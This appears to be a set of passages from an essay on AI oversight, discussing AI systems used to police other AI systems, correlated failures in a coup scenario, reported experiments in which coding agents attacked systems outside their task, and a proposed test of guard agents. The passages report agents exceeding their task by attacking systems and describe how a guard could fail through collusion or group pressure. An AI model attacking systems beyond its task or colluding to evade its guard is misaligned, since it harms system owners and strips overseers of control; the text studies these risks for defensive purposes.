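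That standard may be good enough for office work. If a benefits agency uses one AI system to catch another that is approving false claims, staff can check a random sample by hand each week, recover some of the money and reverse unfair decisions. They learn from real cases as well as tests. An enforcer that misses one case in a hundred could still do better than the human auditors it replaces.

An army can't learn this way about the events that matter most. It may use its AI systems against a rebellious AI force only once, and no exercise would fully reproduce the conflicting orders and false messages of a real coup. Failures also wouldn't be spread evenly over time. If 10,000 copies share a fault that appears only when a president and a court give opposite orders, they may all fail at once after years of perfect results.

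Putting agents in a better-controlled setting can make them much less likely to attack other systems. In OpenAI's early experiments, using the software and standing instructions from its public coding product cut the rate at which agents attacked systems outside their task by more than 99%. But when there are many agents, even a low rate can leave a problem. Suppose the rate falls from 50% to 0.5%. If the 100,000 agents that staff have built on GenAI.mil were all put in the same situation, 500 would still attack, and in July a single agent was enough to start the message board.

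Researchers could test enforcement more directly than the Hugging Face attack did. They could plant a misbehaving agent in a group, appoint another agent as its guard, and let the guard call a human or cut off the misbehaving agent's access. They could then change one condition at a time, such as whether the guard is a copy of the suspect, whether the two can exchange messages, and whether the rest of the group tells the guard to stand down. A government could run this test on its own computers with open models. The results would show how much it gains by choosing a guard from a different developer, though a guard that stops one planted agent may still fail to stop 700.
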